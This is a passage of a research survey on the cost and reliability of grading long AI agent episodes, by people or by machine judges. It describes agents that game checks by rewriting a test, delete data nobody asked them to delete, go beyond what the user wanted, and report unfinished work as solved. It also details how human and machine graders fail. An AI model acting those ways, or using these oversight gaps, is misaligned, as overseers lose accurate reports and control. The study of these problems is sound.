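Companies that sell access to language models charge for each token the model reads and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes. For long episodes, the reading can dominate the bill. Suppose an episode has *T* steps and each step takes up *c* tokens. If the judge reads the whole episode once, it reads:

*c* × *T* tokens

If the judge handles each step in a separate request that contains everything up to that point, it reads one step for the first request, two for the second, and so on up to *T*. The total is:

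*c* × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) ≈ *c* × *T*² ÷ 2 tokens

If each request contains only the most recent *w* steps, the total is about:

*c* × *w* × *T* tokens

Doubling an episode's length doubles the cost of reading it once or using a fixed window, but quadruples the cost of rereading the full history at each step. Hindsight grading with a separate request for each step costs about twice as much as rereading the history.

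The totals that Wang and colleagues report imply that the largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, costs about $4 per million tokens read, and the smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, costs about $0.20. The table applies these prices to one episode of 3,000 steps with 1,000 tokens per step.

| What the judge reads | Tokens read | Cost at $4 per million | Cost at $0.20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode, once | 3 million | $12 | $0.60 |
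| The latest 20 steps, for each step | 60 million | $240 | $12 |
| Everything so far, for each step | 4.5 billion | $18,000 | $900 |
| The whole episode, for each step | 9 billion | $36,000 | $1,800 |

The same judge can therefore cost $12 or $18,000 for the same episode, depending on how the developer arranges the requests. At 55 steps, reading the episode once costs about 22 cents, and rereading the history at every step costs $6, so the wasteful design is still affordable for experiments on short episodes.

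The figure of 1,000 tokens per step is a low estimate. With screenshots, the episodes in *OSWorld-Pro* use about 2,600 tokens per step, which would multiply every cost in the table by 2.6. The raw records in *TRAIL* are much longer, at about 19,000 tokens per entry for SWE-bench, so removing routine logging information before a judge reads them can save money. Wang and colleagues also used the prices for the shortest requests, and a provider may charge more per token for very long ones.

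Short notes on earlier steps are a possible compromise. The sequential judge in *OSWorld-Pro* read one full step at a time plus its own earlier labels. But if each request includes a ten-token note for every earlier step, the notes would total 45 million tokens over 3,000 requests, 15 times as many as the episode itself.

Caching reduces the price of rereading. When many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the model's processed version of it and charge less to reuse it. Wang and colleagues left caching out of their estimates for judges, which matters much more for a judge that rereads the history than for one that reads everything once. If stored text cost a tenth of the normal price, the $18,000 in the table would fall to about $1,800.

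That is still 150 times the price of a single reading, and it would still quadruple if the episode became twice as long. Caching works only while the beginning of the request stays the same, so it helps little with a window that moves forward one step at a time, where every request begins differently. Stored text also expires, by default after five minutes for the Anthropic models that Wang and colleagues used as agents. Caching doesn't change how much a model can take in at once or how well it uses a long record.

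An agent's own costs grow in much the same way, because it normally rereads its history before each action, unless it shortens or summarises the record. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $9.56 per task as an agent in *OSWorld-Pro*, even with caching, and 82 cents as a judge that read the episode once. Grading every step this way would add about 9% to the cost of running that agent. But GPT-5.6 Luna cost 51 cents per task as an agent and completed almost as many tasks, so a developer who paired it with Sol as the judge would spend more on grading than on running the agent.

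### What the money buys

Wang and colleagues compared each judge's labels with the human ones using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. They scored each later label only where the judge had got the preceding one right. The human row shows how well the reviewers' independent labels matched the annotators'.

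| Grader | Cost per episode | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Complete | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 16 hours | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | $0.82 | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | $0.51 | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | $0.05 | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 |
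| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | $0.03 | 90.4 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |

For five cents, a judge can identify which subgoal the agent is working on about as well as a person can, and can usually detect when the agent has completed it. It does badly at judging whether a step made progress, which matters most for step grading. Random guessing would score a little under 50 on that question, and the cheapest model scores 53. Spending sixteen times as much raises the score to 75, still about 20 points below the human score.

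Feasibility grading is harder to improve by spending more. People judged the targeted subgoal to be impossible in 15.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, so paying for more reasoning made its judgments more optimistic and less accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the question itself is part of the difficulty, because a menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. Human graders also agreed least often on feasibility and progress, although they agreed with one another far more than the model judges agreed with them.

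The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and human reviewers almost disappears when they grade subgoals instead of individual steps. The model correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the episode in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. A developer who needs only subgoal grades can therefore replace 16 hours of human work with less than a dollar of machine time and lose little accuracy, at least on desktop tasks of this length. The model can't yet replace human reviewers for judging which of the 55 steps helped.

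If the cost per step stayed constant, using these judges to read 3,000 steps once would cost between about $1.70 and $45, including the text they write. Reading 19,200 episodes would cost between $33,000 and $860,000. These prices apply only if a judge could handle the episode in one request or in pieces that don't overlap. They don't measure whether it would grade step 2,600 as accurately as step 26.

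More detailed grading costs more. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a separate instance of Claude read each episode in full and filled in a structured record of what had gone wrong. The budget ran out after 96 records, with much of the collection still unread. Most of the episodes had fewer than 40 steps.

### Grading throughout training

Training with machine-graded steps is already cheap for short episodes. Liu and colleagues graded every action in their 19,200 training episodes and paid between $22 and $30 per training run, or less than a fifth of a cent per episode. This was partly because their grader, Jev, costs only $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

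Cheaper grades aren't necessarily worse. Liu and colleagues compared Decider v1.2, an open decision model, with the general language model its developers built it from. Decider cost about 43% less per grade and missed 36.5% of the actions that completed a subgoal, compared with 49.6% for the general model. Both error rates are high, but Jev also made mistakes, and its grades still improved the trained agent.

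The $30 figure depends on the episodes being short. Jev rereads the whole episode to grade each action, so episodes of 3,000 steps, at least 100 times as long, would require at least 10,000 times as much reading. The bill for a training run would rise from $30 to $300,000, even if every step were as brief as a command to open a microwave. At 1,000 tokens per step, the bill would be about $7.3 million. Reading each episode once would cut the $7.3 million to about $2,400, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether Jev can grade thousands of actions from one reading.

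Some methods avoid this expense by not using a separate grader. GiGPO, which Liu and colleagues and *AttnSR* (2026) both discuss, finds points where several attempts at a task reached the same situation and compares what the agent did next. This suits a simulated kitchen, where the agent often returns to the same counter. It would probably find few matches in the billing task, where two attempts may never produce exactly the same files.

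*AttnSR* takes its step rewards from the agent itself. When a language model writes, it gives each earlier token a numerical weight, called attention, that controls how much the token influences the next one. The training algorithm already runs the model over each finished episode, so it can record these weights at little extra cost. AttnSR adds them up by step, which shows how strongly each step drew on each earlier one. It then gives the final step a relevance of 1 and works backwards:

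relevance of a step = 0.85 × the sum, over all later steps, of (relevance of the later step × its attention to this step)

A specification that the agent read early on can score highly in this way if later steps kept drawing on it. After a correction that stops the most recent steps from dominating, AttnSR converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The reward for each step before the last is then:

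step reward = 0.25 × confidence × (result of the episode − recent average result) × the step's share

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the attention is weak, spread evenly over many steps, or inconsistent between parts of the model. The step rewards are all positive if the episode went better than average and all negative if it went worse.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 266 of 274 ALFWorld household tasks (97.1%), up from 250 (91.2%). A simpler scheme that gave later steps more reward reached 92.3%, so the attention scores seem to help, although the two schemes also differed in other ways. There was no clear gain on WebShop. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which could be chance given the number of comparisons. Each result comes from one training run, and the agents averaged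 between 6 and 31 steps per episode.

This saving means giving up any independent judgement of the steps. Attention shows which steps the agent relied on, but whether those steps earn a reward or a penalty depends only on the final result. In the billing episode, the rewritten test would therefore still earn a positive reward, and probably a larger one than most steps if the agent referred back to it at the end. A method like this can spread the final mark more sensibly over the episode, but it can't find a mistake that isn't reflected in that mark.

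AttnSR would also have trouble with long episodes, because its step rewards can add up to at most 0.25 per episode, however many steps there are. Over 3,000 steps, that averages less than 0.0001 per step, though a few steps could get more if the attention is concentrated on them. The computation needed for attention between every pair of tokens also grows with the square of the episode's length. The AttnSR paper doesn't measure how much time or memory this adds, even for short episodes.

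## How reliable human graders are on long records

Researchers judge machine graders by how closely they match human labels, so errors in those labels limit what they can learn about the machine graders. Human graders agreed closely on Wang and colleagues' desktop episodes, with kappa between 0.85 and 0.99. Teams that used longer episodes or asked different questions have often found much less agreement.

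Agreement is only part of reliability. A grader can tire and stop noticing mistakes, judge late steps by a different standard from early ones, or copy a machine's suggested answer. Two graders who make the same errors will still agree, so a high kappa doesn't rule out any of these problems.

### Disagreement about what went wrong

For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science look for the root-cause step in failed episodes. The finished dataset contains 1,140 episodes of software repair, command-line work, travel planning, web browsing and service tasks. The episodes average 156 steps, and the longest has 728. The median episode continued for 48 steps after the root-cause step, and 28.4% continued for more than 100.

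Each annotator read the task, the record and the result of the automatic check, then named the root-cause step. They also named the agent responsible, since most of these systems divide the work among several agents. A language model supplied neutral summaries of the activity to help annotators navigate the record. Annotating an episode typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

Of the episodes, 294 had two or three annotators each, which gave 310 pairs of answers to compare. The two annotators chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

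Most disagreements were about which error mattered rather than exactly where it began. Of the 185 pairs that didn't match, only 31 were within five steps of each other. Annotators who blamed the same agent chose the same step 59% of the time, while those who blamed different agents were typically 42 steps apart.

The same could easily happen with the billing episode if customers complained about overcharging and the company reclassified the episode as a failure. One annotator might choose the misread specification at step 400, while another might choose the rewritten test at step 2,600. The rules in *LongRCA Bench* favour the origin of an error over a later failure to catch it, but an annotator who notices the rewritten test still has to trace the problem back 2,200 steps.

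The agreement figures also put a rough upper limit on how often one annotator is right. If each episode has one correct answer and two annotators each find it independently with probability *p*, both are right with probability *p*². They agreed 40.3% of the time, so *p* is at most √0.403, or about 63%. It would be lower if annotators sometimes agreed on the wrong step.

Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team re-examined every episode before release, excluding 60 of the 1,200 it had reviewed. However, 747 of the 1,041 episodes in the main round had only one annotator, so the team could not spot doubtful labels in those episodes by comparing answers.

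Automated graders did worse than people at the same task. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each record in one go, it found the settled root-cause step in 7.6% of episodes. The best of five existing methods raised this to 13.2%, and a new method, RCTA, raised it to 24.1%. RCTA summarises the record in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether an error was already present in another agent's instructions. Stronger models improved RCTA's results only a little. On a 200-episode subset, RCTA found the step in 31.5% of episodes with Kimi K3, the best-performing model, and in 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

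These scores measure how well machines match the settled labels, so they are not directly comparable to the 40.3% agreement between people. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that allows a closer comparison. For each of the 294 episodes with several annotators, they picked one annotator's answer at random and scored the machines against it. They repeated this 10,000 times.

| Comparison on the same 294 episodes | Same step | Within five steps |
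|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| RCTA with one annotator | 23.5% | 36.2% |
| Best existing method with one annotator | 17.6% | 31.1% |
| Model reading the record in one go, with one annotator | 8.3% | 22.1% |

A second person was about 17 percentage points more likely than the best machine method to choose the same step as an annotator, but two people still chose different steps more than half the time.

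### Why some teams found more agreement

Qi and colleagues asked almost the same question and found much higher agreement. Three people annotated each failed episode in their dataset, TrajErrBench. Their agreement on the root-cause step, measured by kappa, was 0.91 on 400 customer-service episodes, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on 86 coding episodes, which averaged 120 steps.

Filtering explains part of the difference. The coding set started with 110 episodes, and Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 in which all three annotators chose different steps. Any two annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on the remaining episodes. Including the dropped episodes lowers the figure to about 52%, which is much closer to the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench*.

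After this correction, agreement falls as episodes get longer, from 91% at 29 steps to 52% at about 120 and 40% at 156. Length may well be a cause, but the tasks also differ. A customer-service agent works under written rules, and the annotators knew which final database entries were wrong. Coding mistakes are harder to identify, and the systems in *LongRCA Bench* often involved several agents. In these comparisons, the same people did not grade short and long versions of one task.

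Graders' reliability also depends on what they are asked. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), graduate students judged whether desktop episodes, averaging about 60 steps, had passed or failed. Pairs of students agreed on 89% to 99% of episodes, depending on the agent, with kappa between 0.77 and 0.88. The students also marked the root cause of each failure, but the paper reports agreement only on passing and failing.

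Their data help explain why finding the cause is harder than recognising the failure. The error became visible a median of 17 steps after the agent made it. In 60% of the failures where the error became visible at all, it appeared only at the final step. A grader can often recognise such a failure from the end of the record, but has to work backwards to find the cause.

Yet graders don't always agree more about single steps than about root causes. In Qi and colleagues' pilot study of 50 failed episodes, which averaged 27 steps, kappa was only 0.54 for identifying mistaken steps, even though graders had to cite specific evidence for each mark. It was 0.38 for judging whether a mistake was later repaired, persisted or did no harm. Length can't explain the low agreement, because these episodes were about as short as the customer-service ones.

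Subgoals may better explain the high agreement in *OSWorld-Pro*. Judging whether a step advanced a particular subgoal is a narrower task than judging whether it was a mistake, because the annotator doesn't have to decide what the agent should have been doing.

But Wang and colleagues' annotators and reviewers also worked far more carefully, spending about 18 minutes on each step, compared with about 12 to 15 seconds in *LongRCA Bench*. Most records in *LongRCA Bench* contain more than 130,000 characters, which take about an hour and a half to read at an ordinary speed. Annotators who finished in 40 minutes must have skimmed or relied on the summaries, so the 40.3% may reflect hurried reading as much as the limits of human judgement. *OSWorld-Pro* also required rework after disagreements, which may have raised its figures further.

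| Source | Question | Average length | Two people agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Did the episode pass? | About 60 steps | 89% to 99% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Which step was the root cause? | 29 steps | 91% | 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues, coding, after filtering | Which step was the root cause? | 120 steps | 67% | 0.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which step was the root cause? | 156 steps | 40% | Not given |
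| Qi and colleagues, pilot | Which steps were mistakes? | 27 steps | Not given | 0.54 |

Practice seems to help graders agree. Before the main round, Zhang and colleagues had the same students annotate 100 episodes to improve how they searched the records and noted evidence. Pairs of students chose the same step 24.7% of the time in that trial and 40.3% in the main round, although the definition of a root cause hadn't changed. The two rounds used different episodes, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases.

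Double grading shows which labels are doubtful but not which are correct. If each person finds the right step 63% of the time, at least two out of three will find it in about 70% of episodes. In TrajErrBench, at least two of the three annotators agreed on 78% of the original coding episodes. When no two annotators agree, an expert can decide, but the expert may also be wrong. Dropping those episodes instead leaves a dataset of unusually clear failures.

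The billing episode is four times as long as the longest episode in *LongRCA Bench*. Agreement could be even lower at that length, or it could be higher if graders had a list of subgoals and enough time to read everything.

### Fatigue

Someone grading the billing episode would see 399 acceptable steps before the first serious mistake and another 999 before the second. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since 1948, when Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research on this decline.

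Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Suppose each step strikes the grader as more or less suspicious. Bad steps look more suspicious on average, but some good steps look worse than some bad ones. The grader's sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the two kinds can be told apart:

d′ = (average suspicion of bad steps − average suspicion of good steps) ÷ standard deviation

The criterion is the level of suspicion at which a grader flags a step. Tired graders may lose sensitivity, so good and bad steps look more alike to them. Or they may raise their criterion, so they still notice the difference but need stronger evidence to flag a step. The table shows both cases, with suspicion normally distributed. The criterion is given in standard deviations above the average for good steps.

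| Grader | d′ | Criterion | Bad steps flagged | Good steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Tired, with lower sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Tired, with a higher criterion | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |

Both tired graders miss half the bad steps, so only their false alarms show whether a grader's criterion has risen or their sensitivity has fallen. If the criterion has risen, a developer could recover some of the missed mistakes by asking graders how confident they are and following up on the steps they were unsure about. This works less well if sensitivity has fallen, because the confidence ratings are then less informative too.

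Psychologists still disagree about which change is more common. Two experiments published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. People in such experiments often raise almost no false alarms from the start, so the rate can't fall any further and a higher criterion can look like lost sensitivity. People may also stop paying attention for a while, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the cause as unresolved and point to motivation and mind wandering as well as limited mental resources.

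The problem may be worse because mistakes are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that found people tend to expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. In the billing episode, where one step in a thousand is seriously wrong, a grader would soon learn to expect the next step to be fine.

Breaks and feedback help. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could restore performance, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. But laboratory signals are usually simple, such as a brighter flash or an irregular clock hand, and they arrive at a fixed pace. A step grader has to reason about code and can slow down or go back, so we can't predict from these results how quickly step grading gets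 worse.

A study by Anthropic comes closer to the work of grading an agent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

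Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers at different points and don't track any one tester over time. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers were already missing about 83% of the commands early on.

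Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell whether those in longer sessions had lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, which suggests that many have a very high criterion or don't read the requests at all. They are much more critical of larger units of work, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections may reflect preference, but people may also find it easier to take one plan seriously than fifty commands.

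The 13.6% figure is a warning about approval requests, but it is a poor estimate of how many bad steps a paid grader would miss. The testers had coding work to do, and each request to approve a command interrupted it. A paid grader's whole job is to look for mistakes, with time to go back and check.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports less favourable earlier results, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said then that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

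Short shifts would be a sensible precaution for long episodes, but these results alone are not enough to set their length. Shifts of 50 steps would divide the billing episode into 60 parts. One person could grade them all with breaks, which would take longer, or a team could split them, but the next grader would have to learn the earlier history at each handover.

A developer could plant mistakes in the record to check whether the shifts were short enough. Suppose it added 60 known bad steps, spread evenly over the episode, and a grader caught 24 of the 30 in the first half but only 15 of the 30 in the second. That fall from 80% to 50% would probably not be due to chance. However, it is hard to make a planted step fit the rest of the record. If the agent appears to delete a folder at step 900 and opens a file in it at step 950, the grader will realise that the deletion was fake. Anthropic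 avoided this problem because its testers were approving live requests and couldn't see what came later.

### Drift in the grader's standard

A grader can stay alert and still change what counts as a good step. For example, the billing agent might run the same unnecessary test forty times, and the grader might mark the first few reruns as neutral and later ones as harmful. This could be a correct response to repetition, or it could be drift, where the standard changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the steps.

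People often work out their standards by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers judging language model outputs quickly changed their criteria as they read more outputs. The paper calls this criteria drift and compares it to teachers revising a marking scheme when they discover which errors are common. Participants also graded inconsistently. The paper suggests that people may need to reconsider their criteria or grade again when the outputs change.

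Some changes to grading criteria are improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people added and adapted criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of whether this is real drift or a response to the particular outputs they saw. The paper describes a risk that experts' liking or disliking of an output could change criteria they had already set based on their knowledge. It treats this as less of a problem for ordinary users, whose needs may only become clear once they see the outputs.

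Both kinds of change cause problems when the grades are used as a training reward. If a grader becomes stricter during an episode, late steps get lower marks than early steps of the same quality, and the agent learns to avoid whatever it tends to do late in a task. If someone grades eight attempts at the billing task one after another, the eighth is held to a stricter standard than the first. Grading sections of the eight attempts in random order would spread the drift more evenly across them, but the grader would have to keep switching between eight histories.

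Repeated items can measure drift directly. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same people rated research ideas in two rounds, with a set of control ideas included in both. The researchers then corrected each person's later ratings by the change in that person's ratings of the controls:

corrected rating = second-round rating − (second-round rating of controls − first-round rating of controls)

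If a grader gave the controls an average of 6 out of 10 in the first round and 5 in the second, the correction would add one point to every rating in the second round.

This is harder to do with steps from an agent episode, because a step's value depends on when it occurs. A search that was sensible at step 100 may be redundant at step 2,000, so a grader who marks it down the second time hasn't necessarily drifted. The controls would have to be short excerpts from other episodes, with the context needed to judge them. Correcting scores by a number of points also works poorly for yes/no labels, because a shift in the grader's standard changes only the labels on borderline steps.

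None of these three studies followed a grader through a long agent episode, so they don't show how much a grader's standard would drift over 3,000 steps. To estimate this, a grader could finish the episode, then regrade a random selection of early and late steps without seeing the original marks. If the early steps got lower marks the second time and the late ones stayed the same, the grader had probably become stricter. But the grader would know how the episode ended, so some changes could come from hindsight instead of drift.

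### Leaning on a machine's suggestions

Suggested labels save time, but they can pull annotators towards the machine's answer, an effect called anchoring. Two annotators who follow the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. This may have contributed to the high agreement in TrajErrBench, where annotators saw the answers of three language models before choosing a root-cause step.

Qi and colleagues checked how often each model's suggestion matched the final human label. On the coding episodes, the match rate ranged from 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.8% for GPT-5.4. On the customer-service episodes, it ranged from 53.2% to 76.8%. They point out that no single model consistently determined the labels.

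That doesn't rule out anchoring, because annotators could have chosen among the three suggestions. The match rates for the coding episodes add up to 136%, so every final label could have come from one of the models. Without information about why the task had failed, GPT-5.4 matched only 10.5% of the coding labels. The suggestions it gave annotators were probably better partly because it had seen the failing tests, but the annotators may also have moved towards them. Every annotator received the suggestions, so there is no comparison group to separate the two effects.

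The model-drafted labels in *Failure as a Process* carry the same risk. The summaries in *LongRCA Bench* described what the agent did without saying where it went wrong, so graders are less likely to anchor on a particular answer, though they may still overlook a step that a summary leaves out.

Hiding the suggestions until a person has given an answer prevents this kind of anchoring but eliminates most of the savings in time. A developer could instead hide them on a random tenth of the steps, which would be 300 steps in the billing episode. If graders agreed with the machine on 95% of steps when they saw its suggestion and 80% when they didn't, the 15-point gap would show how much the suggestions had shifted the labels.

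Pay creates a separate problem, because copying can be the sensible choice for someone who knows that the machine is usually right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model an annotator who can either check a machine's answer or submit it unchanged. If the machine is wrong with probability *p*, and checking catches a proportion *q* of its errors, then:

accuracy of the submitted labels = 1 − *p* × (1 − *q*)

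If a machine's labels are right 99% of the time, a grader who accepts them all without checking is also right 99% of the time. Careful checking can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, so pay based on accuracy hardly rewards it.

Suppose checking a step takes 50 cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of wrong suggestions. If the developer pays a fixed amount for each correct label, checking is worthwhile only when:

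payment × *p* × *q* > cost of checking

The payment would have to exceed $6.25 per label if the machine were wrong 10% of the time, $62.50 at 1%, and $625 at 0.1%. At a 1% error rate, the billing episode would cost about $187,000 to label. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated rules based on accuracy, including spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other annotators, still require payments that grow without limit as the machine improves, so double grading can't fix the incentive by itself.

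Their solution is to show some deliberately wrong suggestions and pay a bonus for each one that the annotator corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the developer plants, not on how often the machine is wrong. If 5% of suggestions were planted errors, a bonus of just over $12.50 would make checking worthwhile in the example above. The billing episode would need 150 planted errors and about $1,500 in bonuses, on top of ordinary pay. Planting a wrong label is easier than planting a bad step, because the record doesn't change.

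The proof assumes that annotators weigh pay against effort and can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors that the machine made earlier and people corrected, since these look natural. For step grading, a developer would need a collection of such errors from episodes of the same kind.

Planted errors would also change what graders expect. In one vigilance experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, the share of trials containing a signal ranged from 2% to 36%. People caught more signals when signals were common, but also raised more false alarms. A grader who learns that one suggestion in twenty is wrong may therefore catch more errors but also flag more good steps. For each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate, someone would have to recheck about 30 more steps of the billing episode.

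## How reliable machine graders are as episodes get longer

In most published tests, machine graders make more mistakes on longer episodes. A longer record contains more text to search, more places where the first error could be, and more correct steps that a grader could flag by mistake. But the main tests of single-step grades use short episodes, and in tests with longer ones, graders usually judge only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

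### A small increase in length

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models on 8,509 steps from 1,000 tool-use episodes. Two people had independently graded each step as +1, 0 or −1. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion.

The best machine grader, Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. The worst, a small Llama model, matched 35.3%. The proportions given for each task set imply that about 63% of the human labels are +1, so a grader that gave every step +1 would have beaten eight of the 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash and the best open model, Qwen3-30B, both gave +1 too often, and many of their mistakes on neutral steps were of this kind.

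Finding the first harmful step was harder. Gemini 3 Flash identified it, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of episodes.

Fan and colleagues then looked at the longest quarter of episodes in each of their four task sets. Every model did worse on these, with step accuracy falling by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7.

Even these episodes were short. In one set, made up of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, only a third of the episodes had four or more steps, and the longest quarter starts somewhere between four and eight steps. In the customer-service set, the longest quarter starts at about 15 steps. Failed episodes were longer than successful ones in three of the four sets, so the longest quarter probably contains harder tasks and more mistakes, and length may not explain the whole drop. These results are a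 reason to expect graders to be less reliable at 3,000 steps, but we can't use them to estimate how much less.

### Late mistakes after a good run

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026; not the *OSWorld-Pro* team) asked graders to compare whole attempts. Each of their 1,171 items contains two attempts at the same task, and the grader picks the better one, so guessing scores 50%. Some of the worse attempts are natural failures, and others are good attempts that the researchers edited to add a fault.

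The best judge averaged 70% accuracy across task types. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens, but several judges fell below 50% on inputs over 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell most for language models that read both attempts in one request. The longest single attempt is just under 30,000 tokens, so only pairs of unusually long attempts exceed 32,000, and the result for those inputs is probably based on few examples.

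The decline looks milder when length is measured in turns. Language model judges scored 71.8% on attempts of 16 to 20 turns and 65.8% on those with more than 30. Reward models that give each attempt a single score fell from 64.8% to 52.0%, barely above chance. The amount of text may therefore matter more than the number of steps. That would be a problem for grading coding agents, whose commands often return pages of output.

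Wang, Hu and colleagues also report that judges often failed to penalise a serious violation when it followed a series of harmless successes. In one of the safety cases, a user got ordinary technical help for more than 30 messages, then asked for a script to disable a badge check on clinical kiosks. Writing that script would be a serious violation, despite the agent's earlier good work. Weaker judges also gave agents credit for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request.

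In the billing episode, 1,199 acceptable steps separate the deleted invoices from the rewritten test. Marking each step separately might reduce this problem, because earlier successes wouldn't count towards the mark for step 2,600. But earlier steps could still influence a grader that reads them for context, and this study didn't test single-step marks.

### Work that looks finished

*AgentHorizon* tests judges on desktop recordings with a median of 121 steps. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers created failures by swapping the instructions within a pair, so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong task. The final set has 523 successes and 850 failures. In one 115-step failure, the annotator makes a polished logo with a pentagon instead of the required triangle.

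The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful episodes and its accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 50%. A judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49%. The evidence it needed was usually earlier in the recording.

GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0% on 528 items that had been difficult for three open models, and they scored 92.6% and 94.6% on the 683 easier items. The difficult recordings were hardly longer, with a median of 122 steps compared with 118. Over this range, how well the mistake was hidden seems to have mattered much more than the length of the recording.

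Unrequested side effects, such as deleting the invoices in the billing episode, were especially hard to recognise. GPT-5.5, the best judge, rejected the recording and correctly named a side effect as the reason in only 24.1% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was next at 12.1%, and it passed one recording that ended with a message to the wrong, company-wide Slack channel.

These figures come from people's recordings paired with the wrong instructions, so they don't cover the loops, crashes and gradual loss of direction common in agents' own failures.

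### Planted faults and clean copies

A judge that flags a bad episode may not have noticed the mistake. It might have flagged the same episode without it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested for this with a simulated refund desk where a correct episode takes about six steps. The test set contains 100 clean episodes and 300 copies with one planted fault each. The key measure compares each faulty copy with its clean original:

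paired discrimination = share of faulty episodes flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

| Grader | Faulty episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, shown the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

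The Llama model caught almost every fault because it flagged almost everything. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without an eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. The reply-only grader flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so it hadn't detected any of the faults.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults. But it rarely checked the final reply against the record. In 50 episodes, the agent handled the case correctly but then made up a promise in its final reply, and the model caught only nine of these. Eight of the nine contained the same sentence about a voucher.

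Planted faults may make graders look better than they are. Mohammadi also had a language model run the refund desk, and automatic checks found 13 bad episodes out of 60. The step-checking grader flagged only six. In the other seven, the agent had stopped early and sent a reply that sounded as if it had solved the problem.

### Scores that rise with length

Machine graders can drift as well. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score unfinished coding episodes against criteria written for each task. The study took one episode for each of 500 software bugs, scored it every ten steps, and treated each score as the probability that the agent would eventually fix the bug.

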